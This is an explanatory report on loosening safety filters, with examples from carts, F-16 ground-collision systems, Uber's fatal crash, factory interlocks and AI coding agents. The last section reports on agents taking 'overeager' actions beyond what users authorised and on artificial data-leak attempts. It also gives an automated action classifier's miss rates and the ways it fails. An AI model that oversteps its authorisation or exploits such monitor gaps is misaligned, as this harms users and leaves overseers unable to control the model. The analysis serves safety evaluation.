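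The new guarantee is only as good as the measurements. If the engineers measured 99 stops, the next stop has a 1% chance of being weaker than all of them, even if conditions stay the same. They can keep a little extra margin to allow for this, or state the guarantee as a probability. If the building gets a new floor, they have to measure again.

Calibrating a threshold on held-out data has the same limitation, and it may leave other parts of the filter untested. The calibration in *AnySafe* guarantees that its image-similarity test recognises a chosen share of true failures. The filter then applies the calibrated threshold to V, but the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the neural network that estimates V. In one test with the simulated car, the threshold was calibrated to recognise at least 99.5% of failures, but the fallback kept the car out of the failure region in only 92.4% of runs.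 Every run started from a state where the car could have stayed out.

Engineers can improve the shape of a safe set without new data. Replacing the straight edge of the cart's safe set with a curved one lets the cart get closer to the wall at low speeds, and every state this adds was already safe.

Computation often limits how large a safe set engineers can use. Wabersich and colleagues report that, for a chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, a classical algorithm had not finished computing the maximal safe set after 24 hours. An approximation built from simpler shapes took about a second, but such approximations leave out some safe states. Predictive filters can use a small safe set because they also accept any state from which the computer can find a plan back to it. Wabersich and Zeilinger note that this can make filters much less conservative, and so more acceptable to users.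 A faster computer can compute longer plans, which let the filter accept more states without reducing protection, as long as the model stays accurate that far ahead.

### Accepting more risk

The simplest way to accept more risk is to cut the margin without learning anything new about the machine. Engineers can also raise the probability of a violation that the filter allows. If the error in the cart's position has a standard deviation of 5 cm, allowing a 5% risk at a single moment instead of 1% reduces the margin from about 12 cm to 8 cm. The filter still guarantees a limit on the risk, but that limit is five times as high.

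Later intervention is harder to classify because raising γ leaves the safe set unchanged but gives up some protection against errors in the model. Borquez and Fisac found on their slippery track that slowing down early provides this protection.

Engineers can also loosen this kind of filter by accident, because γ applies to each cycle. With γ = 0.05 and 20 cycles a second, at least 36% of the margin remains after one second. On a faster computer that runs the same filter 40 times a second, as little as 13% may remain.

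| Change | Example on the cart | Guarantee that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the brakes | Acts at 1.61 m instead of 1.83 m | The same, for conditions like those in the measurements |
| Calibrate a threshold | Acts at a distance chosen from held-out data | A limit on the share of misses, for similar data |
| Use a better-shaped or larger safe set | At 1 m/s, can come within 0.25 m instead of 1 m | The same |
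| Cut the margin | Acts at 1.2 m instead of 1.83 m | Safe only if the errors together use up no more than 0.2 m |
| Allow more violations | Margin for position error falls from 12 cm to 8 cm | Five times the permitted risk |
| Intervene later | Starts slowing at 1.2 m instead of 2 m | The same if the model is exact, with less room for model errors |
| Soften the limit | May exceed the limit at a price | With a large enough penalty, the limit holds whenever some action can meet it |
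| Add an off switch | The filter never brakes while it is off | None while the filter is off |

### Cutting the cart's margin to 1.2 m

Suppose the cart's owner is annoyed that the filter acts at 1.83 m and, without any new measurements, has it act at 1.2 m instead. On a normal run the cart now stops 0.2 m from the wall instead of 0.83 m, so the change removes about three-quarters of the margin.

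If all the errors that the designer allowed for occur together, the sensor places the wall 0.1 m too far away, so the cart really has 1.1 m left when the filter acts. It travels 0.4 m before the brakes respond, which leaves 0.7 m. With the brakes delivering 1.5 m/s², it reaches the wall at √(4 − 2 × 1.5 × 0.7) ≈ 1.4 m/s, with almost half of its kinetic energy. Some of the errors cause a crash on their own:

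| What goes wrong | Filter acts at 1.83 m | Filter acts at 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stops 0.83 m short | Stops 0.2 m short |
| Wall is 0.1 m closer than measured | Stops 0.73 m short | Stops 0.1 m short |
| Brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s² | Stops 0.5 m short | Hits the wall at 0.6 m/s |
| Brakes respond 0.2 s late | Stops 0.43 m short | Hits the wall at 0.9 m/s |
| All three | Stops just at the wall | Hits the wall at 1.4 m/s |

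The owner may not find this out for a long time. Suppose weak brakes and a late response each occur independently on one run in 1,000. Either is now enough to cause a crash, so the cart crashes about once in 500 runs. It still has a 67% chance of completing its first 200 runs without a crash, and the owner may well conclude that the old margin was excessive. But the cart would have had a clean record at 1.83 m too, so the owner can't tell from the record whether 1.2 m is just as safe. At 95% confidence, 200 clean runs rule out only crash rates above about 1.5%.

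Even that calculation assumes that the test runs resemble later ones. If the floor gets wet only in winter, thousands of summer runs provide no evidence about wet floors. A normal run ends safely if the filter acts anywhere beyond 1 m, so it doesn't test the part of the margin that the owner removed. Only runs with weak brakes, a late response or a sensing error test that part.

Engineers can get much better evidence from the same number of runs by recording how hard the brakes worked and how quickly they responded, or by wetting the floor. A few dozen such tests could show that 1.2 m is too short without an accidental crash. They might also justify a smaller reduction, such as the one to 1.61 m.

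### When a limit becomes a preference

Suppose someone pushes the cart, so that it is suddenly 0.9 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. No plan can now avoid the wall, so a predictive filter with hard constraints has no solution, and the rest of its previous plan assumed a different position. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that such a filter fails to provide a safe action when one is most needed. Full braking would still reduce the impact speed to about 0.6 m/s.

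Soft constraints solve this problem by letting the plan exceed a limit. The computer adds a slack variable, which measures how far the plan exceeds the limit, and adds a penalty for that excess to the quantity it minimizes. Softening can therefore increase protection in an emergency. Whether softening reduces protection the rest of the time depends on the size of the penalty.

For example, suppose the speed limit is 1 m/s and the task policy proposes 3 m/s. A filter with a hard constraint chooses the speed u by solving

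minimize (u − 3)², with u ≤ 1.

The answer is u = 1. With a linear penalty of weight w, the problem becomes

minimize (u − 3)² + w · max(0, u − 1).

Above the limit, the penalty rises by w for each extra 1 m/s, while the first term falls at a rate of 2(3 − u). These rates balance at u = 3 − w/2. With a weight of 2, the filter chooses 2 m/s, twice the limit. With a weight of 4 or more, it chooses 1 m/s, as it would under the hard constraint. If the weight is too small, the filter exceeds the limit when doing so helps the task enough to outweigh the penalty.

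A penalty is called exact if it gives the same answer as the hard constraint whenever the machine can meet the limit. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, applied this idea to predictive controllers. A squared penalty is not exact. With w · max(0, u − 1)², the best speed is (3 + w)/(1 + w), which stays above the 1 m/s limit for any finite weight. It is 1.4 m/s for a weight of 4 and 1.02 m/s for a weight of 100.

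The weight that an exact penalty needs also depends on what the task policy proposes. If the policy proposes 10 m/s instead of 3, a weight of 4 lets the cart travel at 8 m/s, and only a weight of 18 or more enforces the limit. A weight tuned on ordinary proposals can therefore fail on an extreme one. In this example, engineers can avoid the problem by minimizing the absolute difference between u and the proposal instead of its square. Each 1 m/s above the limit then reduces that difference by 1 but adds the full weight as a penalty, so any weight above 1 is enough.

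Engineers can't just choose a very large weight, either. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a small linear penalty may not be exact and gives an example in which a large one may do harm. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) says that a large squared penalty can make existing soft-constrained controllers less stable. According to *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance*, designers usually use trial and error to decide how far to soften a limit. But a weight that is too small can pass every trial if none of them includes an extreme proposal.

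Wabersich and Zeilinger describe a method that doesn't need a weight to trade off safety against the task. The computer first finds the smallest total slack that any plan requires, then finds the action closest to the proposed one using only that much slack. If the cart can stop in time, the smallest slack is zero and the filter works exactly like a hard one. If someone has pushed the cart too close, the filter allows only the unavoidable violation, however extreme the proposed action is. The limits on the actions stay hard, because a penalty can't make the brakes stronger.

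### Getting back inside the limits

With this method, the computer always has a solution, but the machine may not return to its safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger added two conditions to the slack calculation. First, the limits become slightly tighter for each later step of the plan. A state that is three steps ahead in one cycle is two steps ahead in the next, where the limit is looser and the state needs less slack. Second, a barrier function governs the last state of the plan. Together, they make the total slack shrink towards zero if nothing else unexpected disturbs the machine.

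Recovery of this kind is useful when a violation does no lasting harm, as when a motor briefly runs too hot. It can't undo a collision, so if the hazard is a wall, the designer has to set the limit some distance in front of it so that the machine can cross the limit and still return.

Wabersich and colleagues' set-based barrier filter has an inner safe set, which the filter tries to keep the system in, and a buffer around it. For example, when the cart is moving at 2 m/s, the filter might try to keep it at least 1.1 m from the wall, even though it can still stop from 1 m. If a push takes the cart to 1.05 m, it has entered the buffer but can still stop in time.

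Inside the safe set, the filter's single tuning parameter, s, plays the same role as γ. In the buffer, the filter must reduce the size of the crossing by at least a fraction s in every cycle. After ten cycles, less than 3% of the original crossing remains with s = 0.3, but about 35% may remain with s = 0.1. Lowering s to smooth the approach can therefore also slow recovery.

In simulation, Wabersich and colleagues started their chain of pendulums outside the inner set and sent it random commands, and it consistently returned. They didn't test recovery on the electric motor because another controller already kept its currents within the safe set. Their proof applies only to linear systems and covers only the buffer. Since the buffer lies within the machine's physical limits, the proof doesn't guarantee recovery after the machine has exceeded one of them. A wider buffer allows recovery from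 larger disturbances but leaves a smaller inner set.

An operator who wants fewer interventions can raise this parameter fairly safely. Even when it is set to its maximum, 1, the filter still blocks any action that would leave the safe set. By contrast, an operator can lower the weight of a soft constraint until the limit no longer holds, and may notice only when the task policy proposes an extreme action.

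### Guardrails as costs in a planning agent

The same question arises for AI agents that plan their own actions. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed an agent that uses a learned world model to predict the results of possible action sequences. A cost module gives each predicted outcome a single number, the "energy", and the agent searches for the sequence with the lowest energy. It carries out the first action or first few, then plans again, much as a predictive filter does.

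The energy is the sum of an intrinsic cost and a trainable critic's estimate of future intrinsic costs. Designers would build the intrinsic cost into the agent, and training could not change it. It might be high when the agent is near a fire or holding a dangerous tool. In slides from LeCun (2023), "guardrail costs" apply to every state the agent predicts, alongside a separate cost for the task.

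LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, which develops such agents. Its website describes systems that plan actions "subject to safety guardrails". In optimization, "subject to" normally introduces hard constraints. LeCun used the same phrase in *World Models*, an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, and said that guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints" (LeCun, 2026). But a diagram in the lecture labels them "Guardrail Costs" and places them beside the "Task Cost", as one would for soft constraints. Neither the website nor the lecture specifies weights or explains what happens when a guardrail conflicts with the task.

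If the guardrails are costs, the task cost could outweigh them, as the speed-limit example shows. Suppose the agent's task cost is (u − 3)² and its guardrail has a weight of 4, which is just enough to hold the speed at 1 m/s. If someone makes the task twice as important, the task cost becomes 2(u − 3)² and the best speed rises to 2 m/s, although nobody has changed the guardrail. The configurator in LeCun's 2022 design, a module that adjusts the others for each task, can also modulate the intrinsic cost. Designers therefore have to make the guardrail term untrainable and also control its size relative to everything else in the energy.

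Uncertainty weakens a guardrail cost further if the agent plans for the average outcome. If breaking a limit adds 100 to the cost, a 1% chance of breaking it adds only 1 to the average cost, so the agent will accept that risk whenever the plan lowers the task cost by more than 1. Planning for the worst case would count the full 100, but it would bring back the conservatism of worst-case margins. LeCun's 2023 slides mention both ways of planning.

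A guardrail on the predicted states can also fail because the agent doesn't plan far enough ahead. Suppose the cart plans half a second ahead, ten times a second, and is 1.9 m from the wall at 2 m/s. If it holds its speed, it ends the plan 0.9 m from the wall, which breaks no limit but is too close to stop in time. Replanning doesn't help, because no plan predicts a collision until the cart is already at 0.9 m. Predictive filters avoid this by requiring every plan to end in a safe set. In LeCun's design, the critic could predict the later collision, but its estimate is learned and has no guarantee.

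An advantage of putting guardrails in the planner rather than in a separate filter is that the agent can account for them from the start. It may then turn early and smoothly instead of heading for a limit and needing a correction. A separate filter could still serve as a backstop, checking the chosen action without considering the task's value.

Neither hard constraints nor large weights would help if the guardrail misjudges what is dangerous. Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody yet knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable agent controllable or kind. If the cost relies on a trained network, an agent that searches widely for low-cost plans will tend to find plans the network wrongly scores as good. Byrnes is concerned with agents far more capable than today's robots,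 but Oh and colleagues saw a small version of this problem when their racing filter searched all possible inputs and sometimes chose unsafe ones that its network wrongly accepted.

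## Why do people switch safety systems off, and what has followed?

The cart's owner moved the braking point but could also have switched the filter off, as F-16 pilots did with several systems meant to stop them from flying into the ground. Crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into terrain cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force figures in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

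### Six warning systems on the F-16

The F-16 had six ground-collision systems that only warned the pilot before it had an automatic one. Amy Burns, who managed the automatic system's development at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the warnings often came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched the systems off. The accident rate per flight hour did not change. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) had identified nuisance warnings as the main limitation of such systems, because pilots quickly learned to "tune out" the warnings, much as users of AI coding agents approve requests without reading them.

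Annoyance only partly explains the flat accident rate. A warning can't help a pilot who has lost consciousness, and a disoriented pilot may miss it or respond with the wrong manoeuvre. The rate doesn't show how many pilots died for these reasons and how many died because they had turned a warning off. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) credit terrain warnings with significantly reducing such accidents, although they believe the benefit has levelled off.

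Two civil crashes are more directly linked to switching off a safety system. RTCA's *January Plenaries* describes how both pilots had silenced their terrain warnings to avoid unwanted alerts and then flew into mountains. In one, near Ketchikan, Alaska, in June 2015, a sightseeing flight hit a wooded slope in poor visibility, killing the pilot and eight passengers. US accident investigators then asked the aviation regulator to find ways to reduce nuisance alerts while keeping the protection, treating the false alarms as part of the hazard along with the pilots' decision to silence them.

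### Why not interfering ranks above preventing collisions

The F-16's current filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), rescued the student pilot over Arizona. Its designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say this order may seem counter-intuitive but was critical to the system's acceptance.

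The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces open-source versions for other aircraft, explains that pilots turn off a system that constantly interferes with normal flying, and so lose its protection. An unnecessary pull-up can also create a new danger by distracting or disorienting the pilot.

Suppose a filter prevents 98% of crashes while it is on, but pilots leave it on for only half their flying. If crashes would otherwise be equally likely in both halves, the filter prevents 49% of them. A filter that prevents only 80% but never gives pilots a reason to turn it off does much better. This argument assumes that pilots have an off switch. The designers could have left it out, but Hobbs and colleagues report that being able to turn the system off was one reason pilots trusted it.

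To meet the second requirement, the designers had to know when an intervention becomes a nuisance. Earlier work had judged this by height above the ground. In flight tests in the 1990s, pilots instead flew towards terrain at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

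The results fitted a single rule, that pilots accept an automatic recovery if it is aggressive and begins no more than 1.5 s before the last moment at which it would still clear the ground. Niedober and colleagues count the 1.5 s back from that moment, whereas Air Force Magazine counts it back from impact, which would come later.

A safety margin works better when measured in time than in height because jets descend faster in some dives than in others. At 400 knots in a 30-degree dive, a jet descends at about 103 m/s, so a 1.5 s margin requires about 154 m of height in addition to what the pull-up itself uses. In a 5-degree dive, the jet descends at about 18 m/s, and the same margin requires only 27 m. A filter that kept 154 m in reserve in both dives would interrupt the shallower dive more than eight seconds before it had to.

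The F-16's designers then used the 1.5 s, which the pilots had set, as the limit for the filter's total error, including errors in the predicted pull-up, the terrain map and the navigation sensors. If the total had exceeded that limit, the engineers would have needed a better map or model, because a wider margin would have annoyed the pilots again. The cart's designer instead added up the separate allowances and accepted the total.

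Burns says the team designed Auto GCAS to take over with 0.25 to 0.8 s left. In the 30-degree dive, that is 26 to 82 m of spare height. A pilot couldn't react in that time, but the computer can roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked its familiar manoeuvre and its display, on which two arrowheads move towards each other as a takeover approaches. Hobbs and colleagues describe research in which one pilot predicted that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

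That prediction seems to have been too pessimistic. A former member of a test squadron told Fighter Sweep that the squadron had three nuisance pull-ups in 1,000 hours of flying, and he still spoke well of the system. This is one pilot's recollection, but *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) also found that Air Force F-16 pilots generally received the system well, based on its first year of interviews.

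### Pilots saved and gaps left open

By the latest count, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since 2014. Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave this figure while announcing that Israel's F-16s would receive the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The figure may be several years old, since Lockheed Martin gives the same total on a web page that refers to June 2019 as a future date. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy also plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

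The FAA VAIL Project adds that no F-16 fitted with Auto GCAS had flown into the ground in this way in more than eight years. This is stronger evidence than the number of rescues, because counting a rescue means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. Changes in training or flying could also have contributed, but six earlier systems had not changed the accident rate.

The first two requirements leave deliberate gaps in the protection. Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly, its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or a subsystem that Auto GCAS depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, and for low flying they can select a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection.

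Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) describes an F-16 crash in South Korea in May 2023. The jet partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off, and within half a minute the fault had disabled its navigation system and Auto GCAS. The pilot was flying in cloud with two horizon displays that disagreed, became disoriented, and ejected 710 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS is designed to protect disoriented pilots, but the fault that disoriented this pilot had also disabled it. Keeping Auto GCAS active without reliable navigation might have been worse, because it could have rolled the jet upside down and pulled it into the ground. The eight-year record doesn't count crashes like this because it covers only aircraft in working order.

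Pilots may also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that some might fly more aggressively because they believe Auto GCAS will always save them, or use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can go. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before.

### Uber's limits on emergency braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had deliberately limited the car's emergency braking. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described this limit in two reports.

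Uber did not enable emergency braking while the car was under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to the preliminary report quoted in Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018). The final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), specifies that if the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, the design did not allow emergency braking just to reduce the impact, and the operator in the driver's seat had to take over.

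The car also had a feature called action suppression, which delayed braking for one second in an emergency. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that Uber's engineers had added it to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
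| 1.2 s | The system determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| About 0.2 s | The one-second delay ends |
| 0.02 s | The operator begins to steer left |
| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The perception errors came first and were separate from the limits on braking. The system classified Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. According to IEEE Spectrum, it treated her as a new object each time the classification changed and lost track of her earlier path, so it couldn't calculate that a collision was likely. When it first detected her, the car was travelling at about 45 mph and was a little over 100 m away. Braking at less than 2 m/s², gentler than the cart's full braking, would have stopped it in time, so the limits on emergency braking would not have mattered if the system had predicted her path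 correctly.

Those limits affected only the last 1.2 s, in which a car at 40 mph covers about 21 m. If the car had braked at once at 7 m/s², a typical figure for hard braking on a dry road, it would have slowed to about 10 mph before reaching Herzberg. If it had braked equally hard after a one-second delay, it would still have been going about 37 mph. The actual difference would have been smaller because brakes take time to build up force, but even a much smaller reduction in speed can determine whether a pedestrian survives.

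The operator was the last protection, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency among the contributing causes.

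Accounts differ on whether the car alerted the operator. According to the preliminary report, Uber had not designed the system to alert her, but Smart Cities Dive mentions an audible alert in its account of the final report. If the alert came after the one-second delay, she had about 0.2 s to respond, too little time for anyone to react.

Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, because their radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings of how they behaved. Only the limits on Uber's own braking were clearly a response to false alarms. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo systems available during automated driving, restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

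Auto GCAS on the F-16 and Uber's car in Tempe both delayed intervention to avoid false alarms, but at different points. Auto GCAS acts just before the last moment at which its recovery would work, so the F-16 still has time to recover after the delay. Uber's one-second delay began only when the system had concluded that a collision was imminent and that its permitted braking couldn't prevent it, so the car lost time in which it could still have reduced the harm. The F-16's designers also automated the recovery because they knew that pilots sometimes can't respond, while Uber relied on a person who had been sitting in a self-driving car for 19 minutes with little to do.

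Streetsblog USA cites a report that Uber was hurrying to offer paid rides in Arizona by the end of the year. It also cites two anonymous sources at the company who said that Uber had made its braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. Uber had a real problem to solve, because a car that often brakes for nothing is unpleasant to ride in and can surprise the drivers behind it. But suppressing the response left the car unprotected when an alarm was real, while better perception would have reduced both false alarms and misses.

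Uber's earlier crash record gave little warning. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its cars had 37 crashes while driving themselves, but they struck something else in only two of them, according to Smart Cities Dive. One car hit a bent bollard, and the other hit a parked car after an operator had taken control. Like the cart's 200 clean runs, most of this driving didn't test the protection that Uber had removed.

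### Waymo's more assertive driving

In 2025 Waymo began loosening its cars' behaviour to make them what it called "confidently assertive". It did so because, it said, passive cars disrupt traffic and it couldn't expand in busy cities with cars that held everyone up. Excess caution does disrupt traffic, as it did to an extreme degree during the San Francisco blackout.

Federal inquiries followed, though not into assertiveness itself. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo issued a software recall over the problem in December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. An assertive car might pass a stopped bus because its software gives too much weight to making progress, but a car might also misread the bus's signals, which would be a perception error like the one in Tempe. The order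 of events doesn't show which explanation is right.

Waymo calculated that its cars' rate of serious-injury crashes, for driving up to September 2025, was roughly 90% below the rate for human drivers in the same areas. Most of that driving took place before the change or close to it, so the overall figure can't show whether assertive driving made the cars safer or more dangerous. Answering that would require crash rates from before and after the change, on similar streets and in similar traffic.

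### How often people disable guards and driver aids

Factories have had the same problem for much longer. Many machines have an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens its guard, and workers can tape the switch down or fit a spare key to it. In 2006, the federation of German accident insurers published a survey in which respondents estimated that workers bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or occasionally. The true rate could be higher or lower.

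Under ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks, designers assess in advance how tempted workers will be to defeat a machine's guard. They list the tasks people do on the machine, such as setting it up, clearing a jam or cleaning it. For each task, they ask whether a worker can do it with the guard working, and what the worker would gain by defeating the guard, such as speed, a better view or less effort. If a task is impossible with the guard working, someone will almost certainly defeat the guard, so the designer should provide another safe way to do the task, such as a mode in which the machine moves slowly while the guard is open. Like the F-16's 1.5 s budget, this approach treats people switching off safety systems as a problem for the designer as well as the user.

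The share of drivers who switch off a safety system can vary widely between systems in the same car. In 2017, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, reported on cars that owners had brought to dealers for service. Systems that warn about leaving a lane or steer the car back were on in about half of the cars that had them, compared with more than nine in ten for systems that warn of a collision ahead or brake to prevent one.

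The gap plausibly exists because lane systems annoy drivers more. A lane system may react whenever a driver drifts over a line or changes lanes without signalling, while a driver may go for weeks without a collision warning. But drivers may also think that a collision matters more, and some cars make it easier to switch one system off than the other. In a later IIHS count, lane systems were on in nearly nine in ten cars, so drivers needn't go on switching them off at a high rate. None of these figures measures how many injuries result when people switch protection off.

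### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a general explanation in a 1997 paper on risk management. He pictured an organisation working inside three boundaries. Crossing the first means financial failure, the second an unacceptable workload, and the third an accident. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures tend to move the work towards the third boundary.

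People notice expense and effort every day, but they usually can't see how close they are to an accident until one happens. They try small variations in how they work and keep those that save money or effort. Extra layers of protection can hide the resulting drift toward an accident, because removing one layer usually has no immediate effect. Eventually, an ordinary variation in one person's work causes an accident because other people's changes have already used up the safety margin.

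Uber's crash fits this account well. The company had removed or weakened several protections, and each change was survivable as long as another protection worked. On the night of the crash, the perception errors, the braking limits and the operator's inattention coincided. But some of the protections were missing by design, and it isn't clear that the company reached that state gradually.

The F-16 pilots who silenced their warnings also fit Rasmussen's account of people saving effort. Their accident rate didn't rise, but it hadn't fallen either as the Air Force added more systems. Auto GCAS then lowered the rate, even though pilots were still under pressure to fly low and complete their missions. It hardly interferes with a normal flight, so they have little reason to turn it off. This suggests that drift is not inevitable and depends heavily on how much a protection interferes with people's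 work.

The model doesn't show whether a particular loosening is a mistake. It represents cutting the cart's margin after testing the brakes and cutting it without any tests as the same move towards the boundary. Similarly, commercial pressure clearly pushed Waymo towards its change, but that doesn't show whether the company removed unnecessary caution or a margin that it will need. Finding out would require measuring the margin as well as the pressure.

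Rasmussen proposed making the boundary visible and helping people cope near it, because he expected general campaigns for caution to need constant effort against the same pressures. The arrowheads on the F-16's display do something similar by showing the pilot how close the takeover is. Rasmussen also expected people to use up some of any margin that designers added, and Lyons and colleagues fear that pilots will do this. If F-16 pilots have begun to fly closer to the ground, the record so far suggests that Auto GCAS has offset the extra risk.

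## How do users and companies loosen the guardrails of commercial AI agents?

F-16 pilots silenced warnings that came too often, and programmers do much the same with approval requests from AI coding agents. The best-measured case is Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its users approved nearly every request, wrote rules to skip requests, or turned the checks off. Anthropic then replaced most requests with an automated check, which is looser than careful human review but stricter than the review most requests were getting.

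### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

By default, Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative" but says it meant a user couldn't start a large task and walk away. In safety filter terms, the agent was the task policy, the user was the monitor, and the fallback was to wait for the user's answer.

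Users had several ways to avoid the wait for approval. They could write allow rules, which let chosen kinds of command run without a prompt. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each new capability then needs its own configuration. They could also start a session in bypass mode, which removes all prompts.

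Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of these rules allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

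Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but people reject plans for many reasons besides danger. To find out whether users were paying attention, someone had to show them a command they should refuse.

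### A planted command for 1,053 testers

Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even when a tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

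The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97%, because the commands were dangerous at both points. But the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. Some testers may not have understood the command, or may never have read the prompts closely.

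Human review also added very little to the automated check. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Stopping every command that either one rejected would have caught 943, or 89.6%, and missed the other 110.

The testers worked in a test environment with no code or data of their own to lose, so they might have read more carefully at their own jobs. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study gives an average over many people and can't identify the few who review well. It also measured only misses, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic designed the study, sells the agent, and gains when customers leave it running for longer. These limitations can't easily explain away the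 gap between 13.6% and 89%, but any particular programmer might see a different gap.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harmful actions at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

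These sessions involved real work, but users chose their own mode. Some programmers switch back to manual approval for their most sensitive tasks, where a mistake does more damage, which could explain part of the gap.

### A fast check and a slower one

Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without a check, because these actions can't change anything. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because programmers can review and undo the edits later. For most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites, a language model called a classifier decides whether to allow or block each one. Anthropic suspends the broadest allow rules while auto mode is on, since they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

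The classifier works in two stages. The first immediately allows or blocks each action and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage examines the same information, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions never reach this slower stage, which keeps the cost down.

To measure how often the filter wrongly blocked actions, Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own employees. To measure how often the filter missed actions it should have blocked, Anthropic used 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what its user authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

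| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. On these figures, it overturns about 95% of the wrong blocks and about 11% of the correct ones. As a result, the share of overeager actions that get through is about two and a half times as high as with the first stage alone. That is a good tradeoff if false alarms are common and dangerous actions are rare.

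The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, about nine of them misses. The true rate could plausibly lie between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

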